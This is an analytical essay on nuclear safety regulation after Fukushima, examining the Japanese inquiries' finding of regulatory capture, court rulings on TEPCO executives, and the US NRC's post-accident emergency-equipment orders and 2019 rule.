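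The criminal case was against three former executives: Muto, Ichiro Takekuro and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata. Prosecutors declined to charge them in 2013, but a panel of citizens overruled that decision in July 2015, and they were indicted in February 2016 (Kaido 2019, *The Truth Cannot Be Hidden*). Kaido, a lawyer on the victims' side, argued that TEPCO consulted JSCE to gain time. He also pointed out that the owner of another plant, Tokai No. 2, had taken precautions based on the forecast. Tokai shut down safely in 2011, although the wave there was much lower.

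The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three men in 2019. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro; Katsumata had died the year before. The Supreme Court found that the forecast had not given the executives enough reason to recognise a realistic possibility of a tsunami higher than 10 metres. In a separate suit by TEPCO's shareholders, the district court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2022 and ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned that judgment in June 2025.

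The 2025 Supreme Court ruling settles the executives' criminal liability. It is much less useful for judging what a regulator should have done, because a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that particular people could foresee the danger. NISA needed far less evidence to ask for a calculation, and in August 2002 it thought the forecast was reason enough to ask.

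## The Japanese parliamentary inquiry's finding of regulatory capture

The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), which the Japanese parliament set up in 2011, examined why the regulators had let operators put off safety work for so many years, whereas the Japanese courts considered what particular officials and executives could have foreseen. The commission blamed regulatory capture, and wrote that the regulators' lack of expertise had led to it. Its evidence that capture was to blame is stronger than its evidence that lack of expertise led to the capture.

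### The commission and its powers

The cabinet had started its own inquiry, the Investigation Committee, in May 2011, but opposition parties doubted that the government could investigate itself. Their motives were partly political. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), an article comparing the Japanese inquiries, describes how the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) feared that the new government would blame earlier LDP governments, which had promoted all the country's reactors. The parties eventually agreed on a law to create a separate parliamentary inquiry, and the law took effect on 30 October 2011.

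Parliament's presiding officers appointed the inquiry's ten members in December. The chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, was a doctor and a former president of the Science Council of Japan. The others included a seismologist, a former chief prosecutor, a chemist, a science journalist and the head of the business association in Okuma, one of the towns evacuated after the accident.

The law let NAIIC demand documents, a power the Investigation Committee lacked. If anyone refused to cooperate, NAIIC could also ask parliament to use its investigative powers. According to the full Japanese report, NAIIC demanded 13 items and never needed to ask parliament. The English summary, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), says that NAIIC had to use its legal right to get evidence about the 1992 blackout questionnaire because NISA had not responded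 to several requests.

In six months, NAIIC held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people, although the Japanese wording shows that this total counts people once for each appearance. It made more than 2,000 requests for documents and questioned 38 witnesses at 19 public meetings. It did not study future energy policy, spent fuel or the restart of other reactors, and its investigators could not enter the most radioactive parts of the plant. It left the detailed design of policies and institutions to the government, so its proposals for a new regulator are mostly principles.

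The English summary is an abridged translation, and NAIIC's notice to readers states that the Japanese version is the official one. The two sometimes differ on who did what. For example, the NSC got the operators to justify ignoring long blackouts, as the Japanese version states, but the English version attributes this to NISA.

### What NAIIC meant by capture

In its English summary, NAIIC defined capture as a state in which "the oversight of the industry by regulators effectively ceases". In the Japanese report, it wrote that oversight had collapsed because regulators and operators had reversed roles. A footnote adds that a captured regulator devotes itself to maximizing the operators' profits. The English definition is broader because oversight can cease for other reasons. For example, an agency with no staff would meet it without having served anybody. Carpenter and Moss would also want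 evidence that the industry had acted deliberately and had plausibly caused part of the failure.

NAIIC's account of how this happened is clearer in the Japanese version of its report. TEPCO feared that new rules would keep its reactors shut for longer and weaken its position in lawsuits. TEPCO knew more than the regulators and had close ties to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). It used both advantages to press for delays and softer standards, largely through the utilities' association, FEPC.

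The regulators gave in because they had less expertise than the operators, because NISA was part of METI, and because they wanted to avoid lawsuits over plants they had declared safe. The wish to avoid lawsuits would have applied even if nobody had lobbied them. When residents sue to close a reactor, an order to strengthen it can look like an admission that it was unsafe before. A regulator that wants to defend its old approvals then has the same interest as the reactor's owner.

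### The seismic re-check

When TEPCO applied to build Units 1 to 3 at Fukushima Daiichi in the late 1960s, experts thought the area had few earthquakes. The designers planned for a maximum ground acceleration of 265 gal. (One gal is one centimetre per second squared, so this was about 27 percent of the acceleration due to gravity.)

The NSC revised its seismic guide in 2006, and NISA asked every operator to re-check its plants against the new version. In March 2008 TEPCO submitted an interim report on Unit 5 that assumed a ground acceleration of 600 gal, more than twice the original figure, and concluded that the unit was safe. NAIIC found that, apart from the reactor building, the report covered only seven of the many pieces of safety-related equipment, but NISA accepted it. TEPCO's reports on the other five units in 2009 were just as limited.

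TEPCO had promised its final report by June 2009 but internally postponed it to January 2016. Its unfinished calculations already showed that the plant needed many reinforcements, yet by March 2011 it had made none at Units 1 to 3. NISA knew the work was urgent, but it treated the re-check as voluntary and let TEPCO fall behind.

TEPCO's new date for re-checking six old reactors was six and a half years after the previous one, and NISA did not hold the company to either. The job was large, and NISA could reasonably have allowed some delay. But a regulator doesn't need engineering expertise to notice that a report is late, so this is some of NAIIC's strongest evidence that oversight had failed.

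The delay also affected the plant's protection against tsunamis. According to the Japanese report, the final stage of the re-check would have covered earthquakes and tsunamis beyond what the designers had assumed. TEPCO obtained its estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami while working on the re-check in 2008. If NISA had enforced the original deadline, TEPCO would probably have had to report that estimate in 2009 or explain the omission.

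### Severe-accident measures left to the operators

A severe accident goes beyond the plant's design basis and badly damages the reactor core. In 1991 an NSC panel decided that operators should plan for such accidents using their own "technical competency" and that regulators should not prescribe the details. The operators' plans covered equipment faults and human error, but not earthquakes or tsunamis.

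Because the measures were voluntary, their equipment did not have to be as reliable as the safety equipment that the rules required. NAIIC pointed out that operators would need this emergency equipment after the required equipment had failed, yet it was often the weaker of the two and so likely to fail first.

The Investigation Committee asked Shunsuke Kondo why the plans had left out natural disasters. Kondo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, had chaired the NSC's working group on probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are. The group had read a 1990 NRC study of five American plants, which found that a very strong earthquake could break the welds holding down the emergency power equipment at one of them, Surry. Kondo said his group had thought that plans made for internal faults would also work after an earthquake, as long as the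 plant did not go over what he called the "cliff-edge".

That judgement was defensible in 1992, when Japan had no established method for estimating earthquake risk, but much harder to defend ten years later. Kondo, who by then chaired the NSC's committee on safety goals, agreed that the method had become good enough to use. "We could have made such a decision," he told the investigators. He had meant to include external events in the second round of the operators' ten-yearly safety reviews. By his account, his committee discussed earthquakes, fires and volcanoes as external events but never tsunamis, although its December 2003 report listed tsunamis too.

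NISA meanwhile made itself less able to check the operators' work. In 2002 it revealed that TEPCO had falsified inspection records, and the following year it made the ten-yearly reviews compulsory. But it also chose to stop receiving the operators' risk assessments and severe-accident plans as part of those reviews, and stopped evaluating them itself.

The Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers reports that Japan had been moving towards compulsory severe-accident rules since about 2000, partly because of developments in Europe. Research on severe accidents almost stopped around 2002, when the evaluation of the operators' existing measures was largely complete. In 2010 the Nuclear Safety Commission's interim report on reactor siting mentioned the need to consider such accidents but left the question for later.

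Voluntary measures can work if operators want to find their own weaknesses. After the accident, Japan's new regulator, the NRA, set up a team to find ways to encourage such measures. In a 2021 summary of the team's 13 meetings, the NRA's secretariat reported that two necessary conditions were missing: an incentive for operators to look for their own shortcomings, and trust between operators and the regulator. The team turned to more basic questions about regulation instead.

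### Lobbying through FEPC

The voluntary system gave the industry plenty of room to negotiate. Around 2010, when the regulators began to consider compulsory severe-accident measures in line with other countries, the operators lobbied hard through FEPC to slow the process. In their negotiating plans, the operators repeatedly aimed to avoid anything that could cause trouble in court and any backfits that would reduce the running time of existing reactors.

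This is NAIIC's best evidence of intent, because it shows that the operators were trying to delay rules for reasons that had little to do with plant safety. NAIIC added that the regulators had uncritically accepted FEPC's proposed regulatory model and had sided with TEPCO in trying to reduce the risk from lawsuits. It also accused them of weakening the revision of the seismic guide.

The evidence on results is less complete. The accident happened while the regulators were still considering new severe-accident rules, so nobody can know how strict the final rules would have been. Almost twenty years earlier, the NSC had decided to leave severe accidents to the operators, and NAIIC's summary contains much less about the industry's part in that decision.

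On 3 March 2011, eight days before the accident, TEPCO also directly asked the science ministry to change government scientists' draft of a new earthquake forecast. The draft described the ninth-century Jogan earthquake, which had sent a large tsunami to the coast of north-eastern Japan. The Investigation Committee reported that TEPCO wanted the text to describe the earthquake's source as unidentified, and objected that readers might think such earthquakes had happened often. The ministry replied that it would consider clearer wording, but its officials told the investigators that they had not intended to change the facts. After the accident, the scientists rewrote the forecast without TEPCO's changes.

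NAIIC also criticized the regulators for asking operators about their intentions before introducing new rules, with the blackout questionnaire as its main example. Asking is not improper in itself. The NRC also consulted utilities on its blackout rule, but it could check what they told it. NISA reviewed tsunami protection in private and kept no records, so outsiders could not see what the operators had asked for or what NISA had conceded.

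### American security measures and emergency planning

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered US operators to prepare for the loss of large areas of a plant. This requirement, section B.5.b of the order, led to extra equipment and training that could also help in a total loss of power. NISA learned about these measures but did not tell Japanese operators. NAIIC thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had told them and TEPCO had acted on the information.

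NISA had some excuse for being careful, because the NRC had kept even the existence of section B.5.b secret in 2002. NAIIC answered that NISA could have protected the sensitive parts and still told the operators what they needed to do. That seems right. But the case does not fit the rest of NAIIC's argument well, because here the regulator knew something the operators did not, and they could not have lobbied against measures they had never heard of. NISA's failure to act looks more like bureaucratic caution or lack of interest than capture.

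Pressure to protect national energy policy also affected emergency planning. In 2006 the NSC began to revise its guidance on protecting residents after an accident, to bring it into line with international standards. According to the Japanese report, NISA feared that the changes would alarm people living near the plants and harm a government-backed programme to use plutonium fuel. The NSC could not persuade NISA, and in effect dropped the new standards. (The English summary attributes the fear to the NSC.) An agency inside METI could be expected to protect the government's energy policy, and NISA did not need prompting from an electricity company to do so.

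After a 2007 earthquake in Niigata, NISA did try to prepare for a nuclear accident and a natural disaster happening at the same time. This time, other government bodies and some local governments that hosted plants resisted, objecting to the burden. NISA had not decided how to proceed when the 2011 earthquake struck.

### Did ignorance cause the capture?

One sentence in the English summary states that "The lack of expertise resulted in 'regulatory capture'". In the Japanese original, the regulators became captives of the operators for reasons "such as" a lack of expertise, which allows for other causes, including the lawsuits and NISA's place in METI. Quoting only the English sentence therefore makes NAIIC's explanation look simpler than it was.

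There is some evidence that the regulators' lack of expertise contributed to their capture. NISA accepted the civil engineers' tsunami method without examining it closely, and NAIIC thought the regulators were too weak to resist the industry's arguments. TEPCO used its greater knowledge of nuclear technology against them in negotiations. An official who can't test a company's reasons for delay may find it hard to reject them.

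But in the cases that mattered most, the regulators knew enough to act. From 2006, NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site would cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi, and that a wave higher than TEPCO's official estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage a reactor core. NISA knew that TEPCO was putting off work to address these risks but gave it no specific instructions. The NSC also knew, and tacitly accepted, that Japan's safety rules covered only three of the five layers of protection in international guidance and left out severe accidents and emergency response.

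Japan also had experts outside NISA. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), a public body that gave NISA technical support, told a government study group in 2005 that methods for assessing earthquake risk were maturing.

NISA's lack of expertise was probably also partly a result of its decision to leave severe accidents to the operators. After that decision, it stopped evaluating risk assessments, and research on the subject largely ended around the same time. A regulator that has decided not to regulate something has little reason to employ people who understand it. Without them, it has to rely on the operators to tell it whether anything has changed, which makes the decision harder to reverse.

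Lack of expertise is therefore a good explanation for why NISA accepted poor analysis, but not for why it ignored missed deadlines and known dangers. More engineers would have helped it judge the analysis, but to enforce deadlines and act on known dangers, NISA had to be willing to make the operators spend money, defend that decision in court and admit that its earlier approvals might have been wrong.

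Whether this amounts to capture depends on the definition. It clearly does by NAIIC's English definition, at least for the seismic re-check and severe accidents. It is less clear by Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition. NAIIC has good evidence that the industry wanted weaker rules and acted to get them, and some evidence that it succeeded. But the regulators' own wish to defend past decisions and METI's wish to promote nuclear power also favoured inaction, so NAIIC cannot easily separate their effects from the industry's influence.

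### How the other inquiries explained the failure

Four large Japanese inquiries reported in 2012. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares them:

| Inquiry | People interviewed | Main explanation for the lack of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation Committee (cabinet) | almost 800 | A belief that severe accidents could not happen in Japan, and regulators without enough staff, knowledge or authority |
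| NAIIC (parliament) | 1,167, with repeats | Collusion between regulators and operators, leading to capture |
| Private inquiry | more than 300 | A "safety myth" that grew out of decades of promoting nuclear power, and weak, divided regulators |
| TEPCO | about 600 | A tsunami larger than anyone could have anticipated |

The Investigation Committee criticized NISA for being badly prepared but said little about its ties to the industry. It judged the government's emergency planning reasonable to some extent, given how government administration works. Its members were generally cautious about assigning motives, perhaps because the prime minister had appointed them. But they worked through the details patiently, and their interview with Kondo explains the gap in severe-accident planning better than a general charge of collusion would. They still recommended a regulator independent of the bodies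 that promoted nuclear power.

A new think tank, the Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation, conducted the private inquiry and refused donations from parties directly related to the accident. TEPCO's top executives would not speak to its investigators or give them documents, so the inquiry relied heavily on the Investigation Committee's interim report for technical matters. Its own contribution was mostly a history of how officials, companies and engineers had told the public for decades that a serious accident was inconceivable, partly because they needed towns to accept reactors. They then avoided evacuation drills and other precautions that might have suggested an accident was possible.

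The private investigators also gave more practical reasons for the regulators' lack of expertise. The power companies had far more money and technical staff, and the Japanese civil service encouraged officials to become generalists, which made it hard for them to build specialist knowledge. NISA and the NSC also had overlapping duties, so it was often unclear which was responsible for a problem.

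These explanations are compatible with NAIIC's explanation. The safety myth helps to explain why a regulator with a conscience could go along with delay, since someone who believes an accident cannot happen will see no harm in a late report. It explains less well why FEPC's negotiators worried about lawsuits and reactor running time, because people who sincerely believed the myth would have had little reason to fear what a re-check might find.

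TEPCO's later statements partly supported NAIIC's findings. In October 2012, an internal task force led by the company's president acknowledged that TEPCO had known about necessary improvements before the accident but had feared the political, economic and legal consequences of making them. In December, a member of the task force accepted NAIIC's criticism of TEPCO's ties with the regulators. TEPCO wanted public support for restarting its Kashiwazaki plant, so it had a reason to appear apologetic. Even so, companies are reluctant to admit publicly that they could have prevented such an accident, so the admission is still useful evidence.

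Ten years after the accident, private investigators conducted a follow-up review of whether these lessons had changed anything. Suzuki wrote in the review's conclusion, *Creating the “shape of this country”*, that it focused on whether safety regulation had overcome the safety myth and whether TEPCO had changed its management and culture. Okuyama, who wrote the chapter on TEPCO using court evidence that NAIIC did not have, considered the company's reform "still only midway".

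### The "Made in Japan" preface

Kurokawa wrote in his preface to the English summary that the disaster was "Made in Japan". He said its fundamental causes lay in Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience", a reluctance to question authority, groupism and insularity. He added that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same.

The Japanese preface does not contain this passage. It does criticize a Japanese "mindset", but ties it to almost fifty years of one-party rule and to careers in which officials and managers joined an organization after university, rose by seniority and stayed for life. Someone with such a career has good reasons to follow precedent and protect the organization. This institutional explanation is more useful because a government can change how it hires and promotes people.

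Culture is also a poor explanation for the differences between Japanese organizations. Kansai Electric questioned the blackout assumption that TEPCO defended, and TEPCO's own engineers disagreed with their managers about tsunamis. The owner of Tokai No. 2 took precautions that TEPCO did not, although NAIIC attributed that plant's escape largely to luck. Kurokawa's argument also somewhat understates the responsibility of the people in charge, since it implies that nobody else would have done better.

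None of this undermines the finding of capture, which NAIIC based on documents and testimony about deadlines, negotiations and rules. But it makes the finding easier for other countries to dismiss, because a foreign regulator that reads only the English preface could conclude that it has nothing to worry about.

### The dispute over earthquake damage

NAIIC also argued that the earthquake might have damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. Workers had seen water leaking on the fourth floor of the reactor building, and operators had stopped a cooling system because they feared a leak. Other reports took their tsunami times from a wave gauge 1.5 kilometres offshore, so one emergency power supply might have failed before the water reached the supply. NAIIC therefore concluded that nobody could rule out a small loss of coolant caused by the earthquake. The other three inquiries thought significant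 earthquake damage unlikely or saw no evidence of it.

The NRA rejected NAIIC's case in an interim report in October 2014. It attributed the loss of emergency power at Unit 1 to the tsunami and traced the water on the fourth floor to the spent fuel pool.

If the NRA is right, the missing seismic reinforcements did not cause the accident, and NAIIC overstated its case when it wrote that TEPCO had "effectively invited" the accident by not finishing the re-check on time. The charge still has some merit, because the re-check would also have covered tsunamis. Whether or not the missing reinforcements contributed to the accident, NISA let TEPCO miss its deadline.

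The dispute is a better reason for caution about NAIIC's judgement of motives. Its members suspected that TEPCO blamed the tsunami to avoid responsibility for a more foreseeable earthquake. TEPCO may have had that motive, but its explanation appears to have been correct.

### What NAIIC recommended

NAIIC made seven recommendations, several of them about independence and expertise. It wanted the new regulator to be independent of the operators, of politicians and of the parts of government that promoted nuclear power. The regulator would have to keep minutes of its negotiations with all three and normally publish them. Parliament would choose the commissioners from a list drawn up by an outside body. Officials who joined the regulator would be barred, without exception, from returning to their old ministries.

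NAIIC proposed improving the regulator's expertise through training and staff exchanges with other countries, and an advisory body with foreign members. It also wanted a legal duty to keep the rules up to date with new research, and it wanted new rules to apply to existing reactors as a general principle. The last proposal directly addresses the seismic re-check, which NISA had treated as voluntary.

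The recommendations contain less about how the regulator should check the operators' technical work. NAIIC wanted to exclude operators from the regulator's decisions, but the regulator would still depend on them for data about their plants. None of the seven recommendations requires the regulator to make its own calculations or gives it a research budget to do so. Better-trained staff would make such calculations possible, but NISA already had access to JNES's expertise and often did not use it.

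NAIIC also called for a permanent parliamentary committee, with its own independent experts, to oversee the regulator, and for an auditing body with the right to inspect the operators' sites. According to a Cabinet Office summary, the recommendations on parliamentary oversight and independent inquiries, and part of the one on monitoring operators, are addressed to parliament. By law, the cabinet must report to parliament every year on what it has done in response to NAIIC.

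The lower house set up a panel on nuclear regulation in April 2013. According to *Lessons From Fukushima*, critics objected that most of its members favoured nuclear power, and a former member of NAIIC suspected that the LDP might use the panel to press the new regulator to loosen its rules.

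## Industry guidance for emergency equipment at US plants after Fukushima

Japan's regulators had left severe-accident planning to the operators, and the NRC had largely done the same. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US industry wrote severe-accident management guidelines for a plant's technical staff to use once the normal emergency procedures have failed to keep the reactor core cool. In 1990 the NRC encouraged licensees to adopt such guidelines but did not require them to. Every plant had them by the end of the decade, and the NRC left them out of its routine inspections.

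### What inspectors found in 2011

After Fukushima, the NRC set up a task force of senior staff to look for weaknesses in its own rules. At the task force's request, resident inspectors at all 104 operating US reactors checked where each plant kept its severe-accident guidelines, how it updated them and how it trained people to use them. ENEWSPF (2011), a news site, reprinted the NRC's results:

| What inspectors looked for | Share of plants |
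|---|---|
| Guidelines kept in the technical support centre, where staff would use them | 97% |
| Initial training for staff | 92% |
| Guidelines kept in the control room | 89% |
| Guidelines used in periodic emergency drills | 61% |
| Guidelines included in the plant's periodic reviews of its procedures | 42% |

According to the NRC's *Summary of Observations*, none of the findings was a significant safety issue, but some plants had guidelines that would not have worked. In *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, Lochbaum (2016) gives the example of Watts Bar in Tennessee, where operators following the guidelines would turn on devices that remove hydrogen before it can explode. The owner had stopped testing and maintaining those devices and planned to remove them. Lochbaum, who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, had taught the guidelines to NRC staff in 2009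 and 2010, and says he began by telling his students that they could not inspect the guidelines.

In its July 2011 report, *Enhancing Reactor Safety in the 21st Century*, the NRC task force blamed the uneven results on the guidelines being voluntary. It explained that NRC inspectors paid little attention to voluntary measures because "there are no requirements to inspect against". It also described the vents that owners of one common type of boiling water reactor had voluntarily installed to relieve pressure in the containment. The designs varied, and some used valves that need alternating current, which operators would have had trouble opening in a blackout.

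The task force recommended that the NRC order licensees to combine the severe-accident guidelines with their other emergency procedures and to train people properly to use them. It wanted groups of reactor owners to write the text together, and it wanted the NRC to endorse acceptable versions in regulatory guides.

### The equipment plants already had

US plants also had some emergency equipment because of section B.5.b of the NRC's 2002 security order, which NISA had not passed on to Japanese operators. Each licensee had to plan how to cool the reactor core and the spent fuel pool, and protect the containment, after an explosion or fire destroyed a large part of the plant. NEI wrote the guide to these measures, NEI 06-12, and the NRC endorsed it in December 2006 in a letter marked for official use only. The resulting instructions are for when the normal chain of command has broken down and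 operators can't follow the usual emergency procedures.

Unlike the severe-accident guidelines, these measures were compulsory, and the NRC inspected them. But they were designed for damage to part of one reactor unit, while the Fukushima tsunami disabled several units at once. The storage requirements also did not ensure that the equipment would survive an earthquake or flood, even one within the plant's design basis.

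The task force wanted an immediate order requiring plants to protect this equipment and add enough for every unit on a site. In the longer term, it wanted a stricter blackout rule. Each plant would have to last at least eight hours on permanently installed equipment, kept either in watertight enclosures or five to six metres above the design flood level. It would then have to last 72 hours with the help of portable equipment, and arrange to bring in more from elsewhere.

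NEI objected that the task force had cited little data from Fukushima for many of its recommendations, according to *NRC's 90 Day Report from the Fukushima Task Force* (2011), a post on the association's blog, NEI Nuclear Notes. The objection was reasonable, since much about the accident was still unknown four months later. It was weaker against the recommendation on severe-accident guidelines, because that recommendation rested partly on inspections of American plants.

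### NEI's proposal and the NRC's order

At public meetings with the NRC in December 2011, the industry presented FLEX, its own plan for "diverse and flexible" ways of coping with an accident. Plants would keep portable equipment, such as pumps, generators and hoses, that operators could connect wherever it was needed. NEI set out the proposal in a letter on 16 December.

The NRC issued order EA-12-049 on 12 March 2012. Its *Issuance of Order to Modify Licenses* (2012) acknowledged that "stakeholder input" had led NRC staff to take a more performance-based approach than they had first planned. The order therefore specified what licensees had to achieve and left most of the means to them.

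The order requires licensees to be able to keep the reactor cores and spent fuel pools cool, and protect the containments, indefinitely, even if every unit on a site loses all alternating current and its normal supply of cooling water at the same time. Licensees must also give the equipment "reasonable protection" from external events. The order sets no eight-hour minimum for installed equipment and no required height above the design flood level. Neither became a requirement later, because the NRC concluded that the order had dealt with the task force's whole recommendation on blackouts.

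Licensees had to submit their plans by 28 February 2013 and finish the work within two refuelling cycles of submitting them or by the end of 2016, whichever came first. The NRC classed the order as necessary for adequate protection of the public, so the cost test for backfits did not apply.

### The three phases and their assumptions

NEI 12-06 is the industry's guide to meeting the order. The strategy has three phases:

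1. Operators use equipment already installed in the plant, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps.
2. They connect portable equipment stored on the site.
3. They bring in equipment and supplies from outside to keep the plant safe indefinitely.

Each phase has to last until the next one is working. Suppose a plant can last six hours on its installed equipment, and a crew needs two hours to bring a generator from storage and one hour to connect it, which leaves three hours to spare. If the owner later adds equipment that drains the batteries in four hours, the crew has only one hour to spare, even though nobody has changed the emergency plan.

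In *Compliance with Order EA-12-049* (2012), which endorsed NEI 12-06 with clarifications, NRC staff therefore told licensees to keep their estimates of the first phase up to date. The estimates had to include the spent fuel pool, which the 1988 blackout rule did not cover, and licensees could not count on the extra power sources some had installed to comply with that rule.

Licensees could, however, assume that the station batteries would still supply power. At Units 1 and 2 of Fukushima Daiichi, the flood had disabled the batteries too. The staff recognized that an accident might destroy the equipment for one phase, and wrote that operators should then move quickly to the next. This advice is sensible, but a crew that needs three hours to connect a generator may not have that long if the batteries fail at the start.

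The treatment of floods and earthquakes was less satisfactory. The staff accepted the guide's method for evaluating these hazards but noted that it "does not purport to compute beyond-design-basis hazard levels". The guide gave licensees no new flood level to plan for, so the obvious level to use was the one in the plant's existing design basis. Emergency equipment required for events beyond the design basis could therefore be stored in a building that was only safe from design-basis events.

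### How the NRC reviewed the guide and the plants

NEI submitted a draft of NEI 12-06 on 4 May 2012. NRC staff published their draft endorsement, with a list of exceptions and clarifications, on 31 May, and received seven comments from the public. NEI put many of the staff's points into a new version on 3 July and many of the remaining ones into another on 3 August. The NRC endorsed the final text on 29 August, less than four months after the first submission. There had been 12 public meetings since the previous December.

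The staff also kept a clarification on equipment quality. Permanently installed blackout equipment still had to meet the NRC's 1988 guidance. For portable equipment, licensees could rely on the maintenance and testing in NEI 12-06 and on standard industry practice. No consensus standard existed for this use, so the staff accepted standards for similar emergency equipment, such as those of the National Fire Protection Association.

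The NRC reviewed each plant's plan and received progress reports every six months. The NRC's *Inspection of the Implementation of Mitigation Strategies* (2015) then instructed inspectors to confirm that licensees had carried out the order. The NRC supervised this work much more closely than it had the severe-accident guidelines. But the inspection instruction refers to NEI 12-06, according to the NRC's list of cited standards. As with NEI 96-07, inspectors could therefore miss anything the guide left out, including larger floods.

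On the day it issued the order, the NRC separately used its power under 10 CFR 50.54(f) to make licensees recalculate the flood and earthquake hazards at their sites with current methods. Licensees therefore designed their emergency measures while still finding out what those measures had to withstand. NRC staff knew from earlier programmes that new methods sometimes produced hazard estimates greater than the design basis.

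### The 2015 letter on changing the measures

In August 2014, NEI asked the NRC to endorse a process for evaluating later changes to these measures. The main question was when a licensee also had to apply 10 CFR 50.59, the rule at issue at San Onofre.

In its reply to NEI, the NRC (2015) accepted the process for changes made under the post-Fukushima orders. If a change affected only the emergency measures, the licensee could evaluate it under NEI 12-06 without a full evaluation under 10 CFR 50.59. The usual rule, 10 CFR 50.59, still applied if the change also affected something described in the plant's safety report. For example, a licensee might need only NEI 12-06 to move its portable pumps to another shed, but it would also have to apply 10 CFR 50.59 if it welded a new hose connection onto a cooling pipe described in the safety report.

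The staff warned licensees to be "cautious about trying to isolate information" in one document to avoid wider evaluations. They expected some changes to affect several sets of requirements, as changes to fire protection had done. The letter was therefore not a general exemption, but it left the first judgement to licensees, who would use the industry-written NEI 12-06, NEI 96-07 and NEI 97-04.

NEI's process also covered emergencies in which operators might have to break a licence condition to protect the public, as NRC rules allow. NRC staff accepted that plants could list such actions in their instructions in advance, but an authorized person still had to decide during the emergency whether to take them.

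### Severe-accident guidelines remain voluntary

NRC staff proposed making the severe-accident guidelines compulsory as part of a wider rule on accidents beyond the design basis. In August 2015 the commissioners told the staff to remove the requirement. Edwin Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, responded in the group's *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans* that the NRC was "allowing the industry to regulate itself".

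Licensees instead wrote to the NRC promising to maintain the severe-accident management guidelines (SAMGs). Lochbaum quoted standard wording from these letters, in which the owners said they expected periodic inspections but that these "will not extend to NRC review and approval of SAMG strategies." This was an improvement on 2011, since inspectors would now look at the guidelines regularly and could find a plant that had failed to update its copy. It is less clear what they could do if an up-to-date copy contained a bad strategy, and Lochbaum doubted that they could fault a plant for poor training if no rule required the training.

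### The 2019 rule and the split vote

The NRC also planned to turn the 2012 order into a permanent rule. The draft final rule that NRC staff sent to the commissioners in December 2016 would have required licensees to account for the recalculated flood and earthquake hazards in their emergency measures. It also included requirements for drills, training, staffing and communications.

On 24 January 2019 the commissioners approved the rule by three votes to two, but removed these provisions. The final version, 10 CFR 50.155, mostly repeats what the orders already required. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) put the cost at about $110,000 per site, mainly for checking that existing arrangements complied. The version proposed in 2015 would have cost about $1.7 million per site, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation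 of Severe Events*.

The majority consisted of chairman Kristine Svinicki and commissioners Annie Caputo and David Wright. *Staff Requirements*, by the NRC's secretary (Vietti-Cook, 2019), records their reasoning on drills, training and the other items that guidance already covered. They concluded that the extra requirements were not necessary for adequate protection, because the orders were sufficient and no new information had changed this. The requirements therefore had to pass the backfit test, and the majority found no basis for concluding that they would make plants substantially safer. On floods and earthquakes, the majority pointed out that the NRC was still reviewing the recalculated hazards plant by plant and could modify, suspend or revoke a licence if necessary.

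Jeff Baran, one of the two NRC commissioners who dissented, wrote to senators in May 2019 that the Commission had repeatedly and unanimously found that plants needed to address the new hazards to protect the public adequately. He argued that the power to order changes at individual plants had never been meant to replace a general requirement. Most of the old flood estimates dated back decades, he wrote, and climate change was making some of them less reliable. He added that the emergency equipment would be useless if it could not survive the flood it was meant for.

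The other dissenter, Stephen Burns, recalled that the Fukushima accident had resulted from a failure to act on new scientific knowledge about natural hazards. He thought it would now be "difficult to convince others that the agency has learned those lessons well".

The dissenters had the better argument about floods and earthquakes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* reported that about two-thirds of US plants faced flood hazards beyond their original design. Whether the emergency equipment at these plants would flood depends on where each plant keeps it, and new information like this should prompt a regulator to ask. The majority's plant-by-plant process could still lead to improvements, but the NRC would have to make a separate case against a licensee for each one.

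Cost is not a strong reason for leaving the requirement out either. NEI said the industry had added more than $4 billion of equipment to protect against extreme events, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons* (2019). That is roughly $60 million per site, based on the approximately 65 sites implied by the NRC's cost figures. The whole proposed rule was estimated to cost $1.7 million per site, which would have added about 3 percent.

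It is unclear how much the industry was responsible for the change. Power Magazine reported that the NRC had generally agreed with power companies' comments that removing the requirement would give them more flexibility. Baran wrote that none of the public comments had questioned the need to protect the equipment, and that nobody, including NEI, had told him they wanted the requirement removed. His account deserves more weight because he took part in the decision and had good reason to mention any industry pressure. If he was right, the vote is weak evidence of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The majority may instead have read the backfit rule strictly.

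### How much the equipment reduces risk

A risk study that gives a plant credit for portable equipment needs an estimate of how often the equipment would work, and the estimate greatly affects the result. After the 1988 rule, the NRC calculated an average risk of core damage from blackouts of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor per year. If portable equipment prevented the damage in nine out of ten of these cases, the risk would fall to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. If it worked in only six out of ten, the risk would be 4.0 × 10⁻⁶, four times as high.

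The loss of the drill requirement matters because routine tests can show how often a pump starts, but they are less useful for showing whether a tired crew could drag it across a flooded site at night and connect it in time. According to the NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis*, the supporting guidance still treats drills as part of an acceptable way to comply. Licensees therefore have a reason to hold drills, but the rule no longer requires them. In 2011, when drills on the severe-accident guidelines were voluntary, about four plants in ten did not hold them regularly.

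Spare equipment can also give false reassurance. If two pumps fail independently, each with a one in ten chance, both will fail one time in a hundred. But if they are stored in the same shed and a flood reaches it, both will fail. A risk study would have to include the recalculated flood level to account for this.

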